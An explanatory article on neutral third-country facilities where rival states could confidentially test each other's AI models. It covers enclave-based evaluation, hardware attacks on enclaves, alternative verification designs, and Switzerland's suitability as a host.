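# Neutral third-country sites for confidential AI model evaluations between rival states

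## Why rival states might test AI models in a third country

A neutral third-country site for AI evaluation is a proposed facility where two rival states could test each other's AI models in a country that sides with neither. Both rivals would guard the building, and the computers inside would release only the test results. The idea is part of the study of verification, which covers how states can check that others are keeping an agreement when there is little goodwill between them. Several research groups described sites of this kind in 2024 and 2025, with the United States and China as the obvious pair of rivals.

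### One model and one test

Suppose a developer in state A has trained a large model, and the government of a rival state, B, suspects that the model could coach an amateur through making a biological weapon. B has a dangerous-capability test of, say, 400 questions that measures how much practical help a model gives with such a task. The model passes if it gives useful help on fewer than 20. Here A is the Owner state, B is the Testing state, and a third country that lends them its territory is the Host state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, uses much the same case as an example of a rule that states might want to check, under which a new model would have to be tested for how far it widens access to weapons of mass destruction.

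State A will not hand over its model's weights, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so State B could run it on its own machines, remove the safeguards and use it in ways A never intended. B will not hand over its test questions, because A's developer could train the model to answer those questions harmlessly while leaving it dangerous on others. Good questions about weapons also reveal some of what B's weapons experts know.

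Suppose state A has an AI model that worries its rival, state B. If A tests the model itself and reports the score, B cannot verify it. If B sends its questions over the internet to a model on A's servers, A can read them, and B cannot tell whether the model that answered is the one it is worried about. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report from an Oxford research group, calls the underlying difficulty the transparency-security tradeoff, which arises when a state believes that the openness needed to prove its good conduct will make it less secure. A and B need a confidential evaluation, a test that keeps the model's weights hidden from B and the questions hidden from A, and whose result both states believe.

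### Enclaves and signed proof

The usual technical proposal relies on an enclave, a protected area of a processor also called a trusted execution environment (TEE). On an ordinary computer, whoever administers the machine can read its memory. An enclave encrypts its part of the memory and decrypts the data only inside the chip, so even the machine's owner should see only scrambled bytes. Intel and AMD build enclaves into server processors. Nvidia offers a related feature on recent AI chips such as the H100, so Harack and colleagues think leading AI hardware needs nothing fundamentally new for the job.

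Besides secrecy, A needs to know what program the enclave is running, which it cannot see for itself. Remote attestation provides evidence of this. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single instruction, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that only a genuine chip should hold. A can check the signature from anywhere.

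In the example, the test would go roughly as follows. A and B read the source code of the test program and agree on it. The site loads the program into an enclave, and the chip issues a signed fingerprint of it. A compares the fingerprint with the code it approved and, if they match, sends the enclave the key that decrypts its weights. B does the same with its questions. The program puts the 400 questions to the model, marks the answers, releases a verdict and wipes the memory. A could still cheat by submitting a safer model than the one it deploys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes checking that the weights and code in the test are the same as those in training or deployment.

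Restricting the test's output does much to protect A's model from theft. Suppose the model has 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 1.6 trillion bits. A pass-or-fail verdict carries one bit. A score from 0 to 400 carries at most log₂(401), or just under 9 bits, so a malicious test program would need about 185 billion runs to smuggle out the weights through the score. Marking each of the 400 questions right or wrong would release 400 bits, still far too few to steal the model, but it would show B where A's model is strong. A and B would therefore need to negotiate how much detail the verdict should contain before testing begins.

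Enclaves remain the leading candidate partly because nothing better is available. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, let one party prove a fact about some data without showing the data, and in principle they could make the special hardware unnecessary. Harack and colleagues consider them impractical at scale for now because they require an enormous amount of computation, though they concede that fast progress there could overturn many of their conclusions. Human inspectors could catch things that a fixed program misses, but nobody can wipe their memories after the test. The same researchers consider an extreme arrangement in which assessors live and work for years in places cut off from outside networks, but doubt that it would work in most cases.

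### Why the place matters

The machine's location matters because enclaves may not protect its contents from a state with physical access. If they worked as described, A could safely let the machine be placed anywhere, even in B's defence ministry. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not hold out against a well-resourced state. In autumn 2025, academic teams showed that an attacker who can touch the machine can get past the protection of commercial enclaves for little money.

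Researchers published three attacks on secure enclaves. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, and WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University in the United States, worked on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. TEE.fail, which followed in late October from much the same American team, worked on the newer DDR5 and so reached the latest Intel and AMD enclaves. KU Leuven put the cost of its hardware at under 50 euros, and *Security Highlight* (2025), a blog post by the test-equipment company Keysight, gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the two earlier attacks. TEE.fail takes about three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog.

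TEE.fail describes how secret attestation keys were extracted, in some cases from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. The Hacker News (2025) quoted the researchers as saying that such keys also undermine Nvidia's protection for AI chips. Someone who holds such a key can sign a false statement that an approved program is running inside an enclave. In the example, A would check the signature, find it valid, and send the decryption key for its weights to an unprotected machine. If the forger were on A's side, B could receive a validly signed "pass" for a test that nobody ran.

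The Hacker News, however, reported no sign that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, and the attack also requires control of the machine's operating system. A thief on the internet would find the attack's requirements hard to meet, but a state that hosts a rival's model in its own data centre would normally meet them.

The chipmakers did not dispute the findings but replied that the attacks fall outside the protection they promise. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel had already said of the two earlier attacks that its memory encryption gives only limited secrecy against someone with physical access. It pointed to an optional feature on newer processors that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and it kept the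 same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). Intel also advised customers to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting." For A and B, this means that the chipmaker handles software attacks and they must physically secure the room themselves.

The location of the machine determines which state can physically attack it. If the machine is in B, B's engineers have unlimited time alone with A's weights, while if it is in A, A can read B's test questions or alter its own results. Harack and colleagues add that a government can control which equipment and staff reach a site on its territory and can monitor the signals that come out, which reassures that government and worries the other about equally. Using a third country keeps the machine out of the hands of the two states that most want to tamper with it.

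Testing in a third country also brings another state close to the hardware. A Host state with no leading model of its own might want A's weights more than B does, or might sell them. The researchers treat the choice of host and the control of the building as separate decisions, and say A and B should make both. In what they call a neutral mutually verified data centre, A and B each inspect and monitor the hardware, and in normal operation nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. Each may also reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device there that can store data. If this works as intended, nobody from A, B or the Host state has unsupervised access to a server. A third country is only one of the possible locations, which also include A's or B's territory, a site in each state, and the low-trust design by Cankaya.

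### Neutrality, inviolability and immunity

People who want to hold the test somewhere neutral often treat three kinds of protection as one, but the differences matter as soon as something goes wrong.

Harack and colleagues ask for a host that is not strongly aligned with either rival, which is a modest requirement. A country can meet it and still have a security service interested in AI and police who may enter any building with a warrant. Neutrality affects what the Host state is likely to want but does not limit its powers.

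Where premises are inviolable, host officials may not enter them, or search or seize anything inside, without consent. This protection does not depend on neutrality. For example, B's police may not enter A's embassy in B's capital without A's consent, even though the two states are rivals. At the test site, inviolability would mean that a customs officer who wants to open a server, or a detective with a court's permission, needs the agreement of the Site operator, the legal body that runs the site.

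Immunity protects an organisation, its property or its staff from courts and legal orders. Suppose that A and B set up an international organisation to operate the site, and a supplier with an unpaid bill asks a local court for the site's records. Inviolability keeps bailiffs out of the building, but the court could still order the director to hand over the records unless she and the organisation have immunity. The organisation's immunity does not automatically cover everyone it deals with. A local maintenance firm that keeps the site's access logs on its own computers is subject to ordinary law unless someone has negotiated otherwise.

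A host state can grant inviolability and immunity in writing, through a host-country agreement like those of the international organisations in Vienna. But it has to maintain its neutrality through its conduct, even in years when one of the rivals is its largest trading partner. A treaty also does not stop someone from secretly tampering with a server rack using a 50-euro device. Harack and colleagues assume that a host can always seize a site by force, whatever it has signed. Seizure is at least visible, so state A learns of it and may have time to destroy its model weights. Secret tampering gives no such warning, so the site needs both legal protection and joint guarding.

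### Where matters stand at the end of 2026

Researchers have taken the idea further than governments. Scher and Thiergart treat the evaluation of one country's models by another as one of three main goals for verification. They expected minimal versions of the enclave approach to be available soon, but added that the science of evaluation is young, so two states might build a perfectly secure site and still not know whether the tests run there measure the danger. Harack and colleagues give the fullest account of a neutral site. They think construction could plausibly begin at once, but that the main technical barriers are security problems with no published robust solution. They call the success or failure of such data centres a major crux for the future of AI verification.

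Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checking, from features inside chips to whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work, so that an agreement can survive the failure of one. Small clusters that rival states can physically secure together are on their list of things still to build. They also distinguish between whether a declared model has the properties its owner claims and whether the owner has undeclared models elsewhere. If state A brings one model to the site, that helps answer only the first question. Their paper dates from July 2025, three months before TEE.fail, and developments since then make the physical security of such clusters more important.

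The United States and China have started to talk about AI. After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

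Describing the US-China AI dialogue in a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the nearest the talks have come to testing in a third country, but neither measure is a shared test site, and two governments can compare how they test models without giving each other access to them.

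Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control. They are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

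US chip policy could make a third-country site harder to equip. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in third countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a republished news report, lists Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as places to which shipments now need a licence, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. An international organisation founded jointly by A and B would presumably not qualify. If A were the United States and B China, a neutral site in Singapore could need US permission to receive advanced American chips.

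## Third country, home soil or a site in each state

A and B could run their 400-question test in at least five places: in A under joint guard, in B, in both states at once, inside an embassy, or in a third country. The enclave, the guards and the single score could be much the same in all of them, but the sites differ in who controls the police, the power line, the data cables and the border. To compare them, it helps to ask which state could take advantage if the guarding failed.

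### Five places for one test

If the test runs in A, the weights stay in a country whose government wants to protect them, and B can reach them only through the people and equipment it sends. AI companies already face a milder version of this problem when outside evaluators work inside them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers vet these evaluators, monitor what they do, screen whatever they take out, and make them wait before joining a competitor. It argues that evaluators under strict enough rules could in some respects be a smaller risk than the developer's own staff, who may be free to move straight to a rival firm. This is less reassuring between states, because a waiting period does nothing about an inspector who works for B's government throughout.

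Testing on A's soil is worse for B. A's engineers could hide a sensor in the wall before B's guards arrive and use it to read B's questions, or they could tamper with the machine to produce a pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods for testing companies' private models protect the evaluators' secrets especially poorly, even though those evaluators do not have to worry about the host's secret service. For any inspection at home, Scher and Thiergart add the condition that AI data centres be kept off military bases, where inspectors could pick up secrets unrelated to AI.

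On B's soil, B could instead copy A's weights, or forge a fail to delay the release of A's model. Theft of the weights would be harder to undo than a leak of B's questions, because B's experts can write new questions with some effort, whereas A can never recall a stolen copy. An Owner state would probably accept a site on B's soil only for a model whose theft it could tolerate.

With a site in each state, A and B could run the same test at both sites and compare the scores. If they fix the model's settings so that it always gives the same answers, a forged pass in A would not match an honest fail in B. The mismatch would show that someone had cheated, but not who. The drawback is that A's weights would be in B and B's questions would be in A. Alternatively, each state could host the tests of its own models. Both states would then be testing on home soil, with some deterrence because each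 holds the other's questions. That deterrence is weak because a state could read the questions without leaving a trace.

An embassy would leave one state alone with material the other needs to protect. Harack and colleagues mention embassies as an example of local control inside another state's territory. In B's embassy in A's capital, B could copy the weights, and A's police could not enter to stop it because embassies are inviolable. In A's embassy in B's capital, A would be alone with the questions and the machine that marks the answers, and its weights would be in its rival's capital. Having both states guard the room would solve this, but the embassy would then have to admit its rival's guards, which would remove most of the reason for using an embassy.

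In a third country, neither rival controls the area around the evaluation room, and both guard the room itself. The danger comes from the host state, acting alone or with one of the rivals.

The table lists the state best placed to do each thing if the guarding fails. A is the Owner state and B is the Testing state.

| Location | Copy the weights | Read the tests | Falsify the result | Stop the session |
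|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's soil, joint guard | B, through its inspectors or their equipment | A | A | A, or B by walking out |
| B's soil, joint guard | B | A, through its guards | B | B, or A by wiping the machine |
| A site in each state, same test at both | B, at its own site | A, at its own site | Neither without a mismatch between the scores | Either, at its own site |
| B's embassy in A's capital | B | A, by intercepting signals from the building | B | B, or A by cutting the power |
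| Third country, joint guard | The host, alone or with one rival | The host, alone or with one rival | The host, alone or with one rival | The host, A or B |

Some cheating does not depend on the location. A could submit its tamer model at any of the five sites, and a chip made with a secret flaw would have that flaw in Vienna, Washington or Beijing.

The two sides' concerns also vary from case to case. Harack and colleagues describe a case where a highly sensitive military model has to meet fairly generic rules. The tests are hardly secret, so A's worry outweighs B's and A's soil is the natural site. The choice is harder when the Testing state uses costly and secret tests of its own, as B does in the example, because then each side has something it must keep secret.

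### A design that keeps the data at home

The most developed argument for A's soil is in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper published in June by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation. Naci Cankaya wants to continuously monitor everything a rival's data centre does, which is a larger job than testing one model once. His rules would include bans on running unapproved models, even inside the company, and on using approved ones for purposes such as fraud or weapons work. A model might earn approval by passing a standard set of evaluations.

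Cankaya's central rule is that confidential data never leaves the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. He also does not rely on enclaves, because he doubts that commercial vendors can resist foreign governments, let alone their own. He treats any chip as untrusted unless the state relying on it made it, even if that state has inspected it. He points out that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In his design, A and B therefore each bring their own computers, and the only parts both must be able to inspect are simple ones with no logic, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres.

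Guards and sensors are in place before any computing starts. The two states continuously monitor who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. B installs sensors that detect suspicious radio or sound signals and can transmit only an alarm. Inspectors check random samples of the equipment, and A may insist that B's inspection teams include people of different backgrounds who watch each other.

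The first half of the process, capturing evidence, runs all the time. Take a user who sends one question to A's model:

1. The question enters a group of servers over a network cable and the answer leaves by the same route. A tap, a small device on the cable, sees both go past among all the other traffic.
2. The tap computes a hash of each batch of traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint of the kind used in remote attestation, and nobody can work back from it to the question or the answer. The tap adds no time stamps, since B could hide stolen data in the last digits of a time. A and B note the time themselves when the hash arrives.
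3. The hash leaves through a fibre that splits in two, so A and B receive the same thing. On the way, A's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back into fresh light, which removes any message hidden in the beam. B gets a copy of the forwarded signal and can check that A changed nothing.
4. A computes the same hash from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that B's tap sent only what it should.
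5. A stores the traffic itself, or keeps the means of reproducing it, together with a list of what each stretch of it was.

At this point B holds a pile of fingerprints and has learned nothing about the user's question. The second half, evaluating the evidence, begins whenever B wants to check something:

1. B picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link into a sealed room in A's data centre. A can watch the link to make sure that nothing comes back along it.
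2. A supplies the stored traffic behind those hashes, along with the technical details needed to repeat the computation, such as the software version and how many requests the chips handled together.
3. At least three separate sets of computers take in the same data. A trusts one, B trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Each checks that the data matches the hashes.
4. Each set runs the model again on the user's question and checks that the answer comes out the same.
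5. Each then screens the work against the rules, for instance whether the model was on the approved list and whether the user was asking for something forbidden.
6. The computers compare verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.
7. The verdict goes out to A and B together through the same kind of cleaned link as before. If all is well it contains little more than the hashes that B asked about. If not, it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

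The process can also stop early. If A cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, A may have lied about what it ran or the equipment may have a fault, and the two states have to investigate. If the computers disagree with each other, no verdict leaves the room and the states must again investigate. B could cause such disagreements on purpose to get information out of the room, one bit at a time, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how many faults to tolerate.

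B can check random samples instead of every record because A has to escape detection in every check. If a fraction p of A's records is false and B checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1% of the records are false, B has a 95% chance of catching one with 300 checks. If 0.1% are false, B needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. Neither number grows with the size of the data centre.

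Cankaya presents it as a draft and invites corrections. He leaves several questions open, including how to install the equipment and power the sealed room securely, where B's end of the link should be, and how to tell a malfunction from a deliberate violation. Nobody has yet built one of the components, a filter that strips hidden signals out of network traffic, in the fixed hardware he thinks a treaty would need. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper from late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly write that verification mechanisms in general vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing.

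### The case against leaving home

There is a case for Cankaya's ban on moving even encrypted data, although an encrypted file is useless to a thief without the key. A model cannot answer questions while it is encrypted, so a test abroad requires the weights and the key to be in the same machine in another country at some point. Encryption protects the weights in transit but does much less to protect them at the test site, where the enclave is exposed to physical attacks. Someone who copies the encrypted file in transit can also keep it for years and wait for the key to leak.

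The loss would be permanent, so small risks add up over repeated sessions. If A believed that each session abroad carried a 1% chance of losing the weights, and it held 20 sessions a year, the chance of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The 1% is invented, and nobody has a measured figure. An Owner state might therefore accept a single test abroad but refuse a programme of them.

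With a site in a third country, A has to worry not only about B, as it would at home, but also about the host state and about the two working together. It must judge the intentions of a government whose politics may change after the next election. The site also needs the same protection as the data centre where the model is already stored, but without the owner's own police around it. If the agreement collapses, the host will have the equipment, and Harack and colleagues expect states to consider that before they sign.

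A test abroad may also be of limited value. The site can examine only the model that A brings, so B still needs some check in A's data centres, perhaps a version of Cankaya's taps. If B already has trusted equipment and inspectors there, the two states could run the test in a sealed room next door, and there may be little reason to fly the weights to a third country. This seems to be the hardest objection to answer, because it would hold even if the neutral site were perfectly secure.

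A smaller drawback is delay. Developers revise their models often, and each new version would need another trip, another round of inspections and another wipe of the machines. A test that takes an afternoon in A might take weeks abroad.

### What neutral ground gives the Testing state

Some of these objections are weaker than they first appear. The weights are not especially safe at home. According to Harack and colleagues, no civilian AI data centre is currently believed able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities. The copy that A uses every day is on servers that customers reach over the internet. A second copy that spends two days on an offline machine, with A's own guards beside it, adds to a danger that A already faces.

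Cankaya's design doesn't keep B's equipment away from the weights either. Computers that B controls in the sealed room work directly on A's model, and Cankaya accepts that a leak of even a few bits could matter there. A can tolerate the room because it is small, perhaps three racks, and A can guard it with extreme care. A could also guard three racks abroad, but it would not control the area outside.

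The design protects B's questions much less well. Every input goes to every party's computers, so if B used the sealed room for its 400 questions, they would arrive on a machine that A built, in a building that A owns. That does no harm if the test is a standard one that everyone knows, but if the questions are secret, B has to trust its guards to notice anything A does to the machine, in a building whose walls A had years to prepare.

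The main difference in a third country is that the state controlling the surroundings supplies none of the guards inside. On home soil, it supplies half of them. If A wants to tamper with the machine in its own data centre, it has to deceive only B's guards, and its own guards can help. In a third country, an attack by the host has to get past guards from both A and B, who both want to stop it. Neither rival can send in its police, or cut the power and blame its own electricity company. B would have more reason to trust a pass from such a site than one from A's territory, and it is in A's interest that B believes the result.

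Collusion is the exception. If the Host state secretly works for B, the site is effectively B's soil, and worse, A does not know it. If A cared only about protecting its weights, it would always do better to test on its own soil. It gains from going abroad only if it wants something it cannot get at home, such as a result that B will accept or the right to test B's models on the same terms.

Having the same terms for both states also matters politically. Both would send people abroad, pay for the site and expose a valuable model, and neither would have to explain to its public why a rival's officials were in its data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) rates on-site inspections as more reassuring than monitoring from outside, for example through energy use and hardware imports. But inspections require the inspected state's consent, which seems unlikely soon.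 In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, written after the September summit, experts did not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation or comprehensive AI governance, and thought a mechanism for reporting incidents more likely. Opening a building in a third country for a week would be a smaller concession for either government than installing taps in every large data centre, though it would also give them less information.

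Harack and colleagues conclude that hosting verification in a neutral state might be one of the best options overall. Data security aside, they doubt that the host would gain much diplomatic or military power, and they expect it would gain even less if several countries had sites. They don't estimate the probability that a host would collude, although the comparison with home soil depends on that probability more than on anything else.

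### Tests that can travel and tests that cannot

A third country is best suited to a short test of one finished model. In the running example, the weights come to 200 gigabytes and fit on a single portable drive. The questions take up far less space, and the result is one number. A and B can inspect the machine, load it, run the test, wipe it and go home. The weights are exposed for only a few days, and the site has no reason to keep a copy. Most of what can go wrong happens in one room during a known period, while both sides have their best people watching.

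The case for a third-country site is strongest when B's questions are as sensitive as A's weights, as when the questions are about weapons. It is weaker when the questions are public, because B then risks little on A's soil except a forged result. It is also weaker for long studies with many participants, such as one in which volunteers work with the model for weeks, because each additional person must be vetted.

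Continuous monitoring of a deployed model does not suit a third country, because the evidence is produced where the model runs. The taps have to be on the cables of A's own servers, and Cankaya expects his system to screen millions of workloads a day, even with sparse sampling. Sending the captured traffic abroad would expose customers' data in bulk, when the same check could be done on site.

Monitoring of training is even harder to move abroad. The chips in a training run exchange far more data with each other than they send outside, so Cankaya's approach needs either a guarded perimeter around the whole cluster or taps that can handle enormous data flows. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also places its checking devices in the data centres that train the most powerful models, and acknowledges that they reveal nothing about data centres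 without them. A building in a third country also misses those data centres, and it covers none of the places where training happens.

Proposals differ on where to do spot-checking, which falls between a single test and continuous monitoring. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that a developer save snapshots of its model throughout training, so that the checking side could have selected parts of the run repeated on a neutral cluster. A trusted third party could maintain the cluster, or the two sides could oversee it together. In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, still proposed sending the data behind a challenged hash to a separate verification facility. Two months later, a paper by Cankaya made staying on site the default.

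Even then he leaves the question partly open. He thinks a sealed room inside each data centre would help protect A's secrets because nothing has to leave, but having fewer rooms would also help because each one is another place that can leak. A shared room would need a secure way of moving data out of the data centres, and he asks what procedure the responsible authorities would accept. If there is an acceptable one, the shared room could be in a third country and host spot checks of training along with the single tests. Spot checks would still suit it less well than single tests, since each might expose training data and code as well as a snapshot of the weights, and B would want many of them.

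Harack and colleagues describe one arrangement that would allow continuous monitoring abroad, in which the AI work itself is done there. If A and B trained or ran some of their models in large neutral data centres, the checks could run on neighbouring machines and the data would never have to travel. Each state would also have a reason to stay in the agreement, because it could lose the chips it had placed there if it left. They suggest that rivals might move computing power to neutral territory gradually and in step. For now, the two governments have not agreed to test even one model on neutral territory, and this arrangement would require them to place some of their most valuable machines there.

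## Choosing the host: Switzerland, Austria and Singapore compared

Switzerland, Austria and Singapore each have a different basis for claiming to be aligned with neither rival, which in this comparison are the United States (A) and China (B). Switzerland has been neutral for centuries. Austria is also neutral, but it belongs to the European Union (EU), which shapes much of its foreign policy. Singapore has no neutral status in law but presents itself as a country that all sides can do business with.

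### Six things to compare

A and B would want to look at six things in each candidate:

- The legal basis of its neutrality. A treaty or a constitution may commit the host to stay neutral, and the host may or may not be free to drop the commitment on its own.
- Its record on sanctions. A host that sanctions B may have to block B's payments, spare parts or visas, and the site could stop working although nobody has attacked it.
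- Its security ties to each rival, such as alliances, foreign bases, arms purchases and shared intelligence.
- Its economic dependence on each rival, because a state that can damage the host's economy can put pressure on its government.
- Its experience of hosting international organisations and talks between hostile states.
- The electricity and data-centre space it has available.

Any of the three countries could supply the power and space for a single test, so these matter little at first. They would start to matter if A and B moved some of their ordinary AI work to neutral ground. Switzerland has some recent experience with large AI machines. It has put more than 100 million francs into its Alps supercomputer and a national AI programme, according to Swissinfo's *Suíça busca autonomia digital frente às “big techs” de IA*.

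### What neutrality obliges a host to do

In international law, neutrality means staying out of wars between other states, which is much narrower than treating two sides alike. The rules come from two Hague Conventions of 1907 and from what states have done since. According to the Swiss foreign ministry's *Neutrality* (FDFA, 2026), a neutral state's main duties are to take no part in wars, give the warring parties no military support, keep its territory closed to them, and treat them equally when private firms export military equipment.

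Those duties do not extend to civilian computer chips, cloud services or visas for engineers, and they apply only during a war between states. The Swiss Federal Council's statement of its own doctrine, *Clarity and guidance on neutrality policy* (2022), is explicit on this point. In peacetime, a permanently neutral state only has to avoid commitments that would stop it from being neutral later, such as joining an alliance. A and B are rivals at peace, so a neutral host could ban B's network equipment, copy A's chip restrictions and keep B's companies out of its universities without breaching the law of neutrality.

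The law of neutrality would add only limited protection in a war. When Switzerland sanctioned Russia over the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Federal Council held that the law neither required nor prohibited economic sanctions. But because Switzerland had restricted exports of certain military goods to Russia, the law required it to restrict the same goods to Ukraine, and it turned down requests for helmets and bulletproof vests for Ukrainian soldiers. This duty of equal treatment did not extend to financial measures, such as those on bank accounts. Whether the duty would cover advanced AI chips is unclear, since the Federal Council concedes that the term "militarily relevant goods" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Swissinfo reports that some international lawyers think the UN Charter overrides the duty when one side is the aggressor.

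The law of neutrality also offers little protection against hacking. The Federal Council applies it to a cyber operation only when there is an armed conflict between states, the operation is equivalent to direct military action, and international law attributes the attack to a state. If A's hackers broke into the test site in peacetime to read B's 400 questions, B could not invoke the host's neutrality, because there would be no armed conflict and copying a file is hardly equivalent to direct military action.

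If A and B went to war, the host's neutrality could lead it to close the site. The host would have to keep its territory closed to both of them, and the Federal Council adds that warring states may not use installations on neutral territory for cyber operations. The host's lawyers might decide that these rules cover a building guarded by both enemies, with one side's best model inside. A UN Security Council decision would suspend the law of neutrality, but one is unlikely because the United States and China both have a veto.

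The Swiss use the term "neutrality policy" for the steps beyond these duties that a neutral state chooses to take so that others believe in its neutrality. A government can change this policy without breaking any law, so A and B learn more from how each host has behaved under pressure than from its legal status.

### Switzerland

Switzerland's neutrality is the oldest of the three. The great powers recognised it in 1815, after the Napoleonic wars, and declared it to be in the interest of Europe as a whole. According to the Federal Council, Switzerland may still give up the status unilaterally. The constitution requires the government to safeguard neutrality but doesn't make it an aim of the state. A reversal looks unlikely, though. In surveys by ETH Zurich, 97% of Swiss respondents supported neutrality at the beginning of 2022, and 89% still did after the invasion of Ukraine. Public opinion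 moved faster in Sweden and Finland, which had stayed out of NATO during and after the Cold War but began the process of joining four months after the invasion.

The Swiss government decides on sanctions case by case, and three of its decisions are relevant to a test site. When the EU and the United States tightened their sanctions on Iran in 2011, Switzerland left out the EU's oil embargo and its measures against Iran's central bank, largely to protect its role as a go-between for the United States and Iran. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Switzerland was chairing the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which both Russia and Western states belong. It adopted the sanctions that concerned Crimea itself, but otherwise only stopped people from using Switzerland to get round the EU's rules. In 2022 it had no such post and adopted the EU's packages against Russia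 almost in full, leaving out a ban on certain Russian broadcasters.

Twice, a Swiss government with a role serving both sides held back. Hosting a site for A and B might make it similarly careful, which is encouraging for B. But this inference rests on two cases, and the Federal Council also cites the scale of the 2022 war and Russia's conduct as reasons for treating that war differently. A large enough crisis could outweigh the host's wish to keep its role.

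Switzerland has sometimes refused to cooperate with the United States and its allies. During the Iraq war it suspended export licences for the United States and the United Kingdom, and it later rejected American requests to cross its territory on the way to strikes in Syria. In 2022 it refused to let Germany and Denmark pass Swiss-made weapons on to Ukraine. The Federal Council notes that European and English-speaking countries now take a negative view of Swiss neutrality, while opinion in Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America is largely favourable. An American negotiator might worry more about Switzerland refusing to cooperate at an awkward moment than about it siding with China.

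Russia's reaction to the 2022 sanctions gives some idea of how a sanctioned rival would treat the host. In August 2022 Russia rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Russia and Russia's in Ukraine because it no longer considered Switzerland neutral, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Russia says Swiss no longer neutral, can't act as go-between with Ukraine* (2022). Swissinfo's *Russia considers relocating South Caucasus talks from Switzerland* reports that Russia also raised the idea of moving a set of regional peace talks out of Geneva. Yet a Russian delegation came to Geneva in February 2026 for talks on Ukraine. Russia's ambassador told the state news agency TASS that Geneva was chosen for logistical reasons and that Switzerland was still not neutral (*Russia still views Switzerland as not neutral*).

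A state may therefore denounce a host and still attend meetings there when doing so serves its interests. Using a test site requires more trust in the host than attending a conference, because the state could leave confidential material behind.

On 27 September 2026, Swiss voters rejected the Neutrality Initiative by 70.15% to 29.85%, according to the FDFA. Every canton voted against it, Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reported. The initiative would have written a stricter neutrality into the constitution, barring military alliances, limiting security cooperation with other countries and stopping the government from sanctioning states at war unless the UN had done so first. It was a response to the sanctions on Russia, and Moscow urged a yes vote, according to The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality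 by big margin*. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said afterwards that Switzerland would continue to decide on economic sanctions case by case and would still join no military alliance.

For B, the result removes the prospect of a constitutional guarantee, but that guarantee covered only sanctions on states at war and would not have stopped Switzerland from restricting Chinese technology in peacetime. B might care more about how the 2022 decision came about. Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative* describes a government that hesitated briefly and then adopted the EU's sanctions under international pressure. In a dispute between the United States and China, much of any such pressure on Bern would come from the United States and its allies.

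China's stronger objection would probably be to the amount of American technology in the country. Google's Zurich office is its largest engineering centre outside the United States, and Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have put more money into research in the city over the past two years, according to Swissinfo's *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword*. The developer of a model under test could have a laboratory about an hour from the site, with staff who know the model well. The Swiss administration also runs largely on Microsoft software. In *How Switzerland can move towards an independent digital future*, Sommer presents the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft's argument that this dependence already affects policy, citing a Swiss pledge, made during tariff talks with the United States, not to tax digital services. That is an advocate's interpretation, but Chinese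 officials could easily adopt it. They would also remember Crypto AG, the Swiss maker of cipher machines that American and West German intelligence secretly owned.

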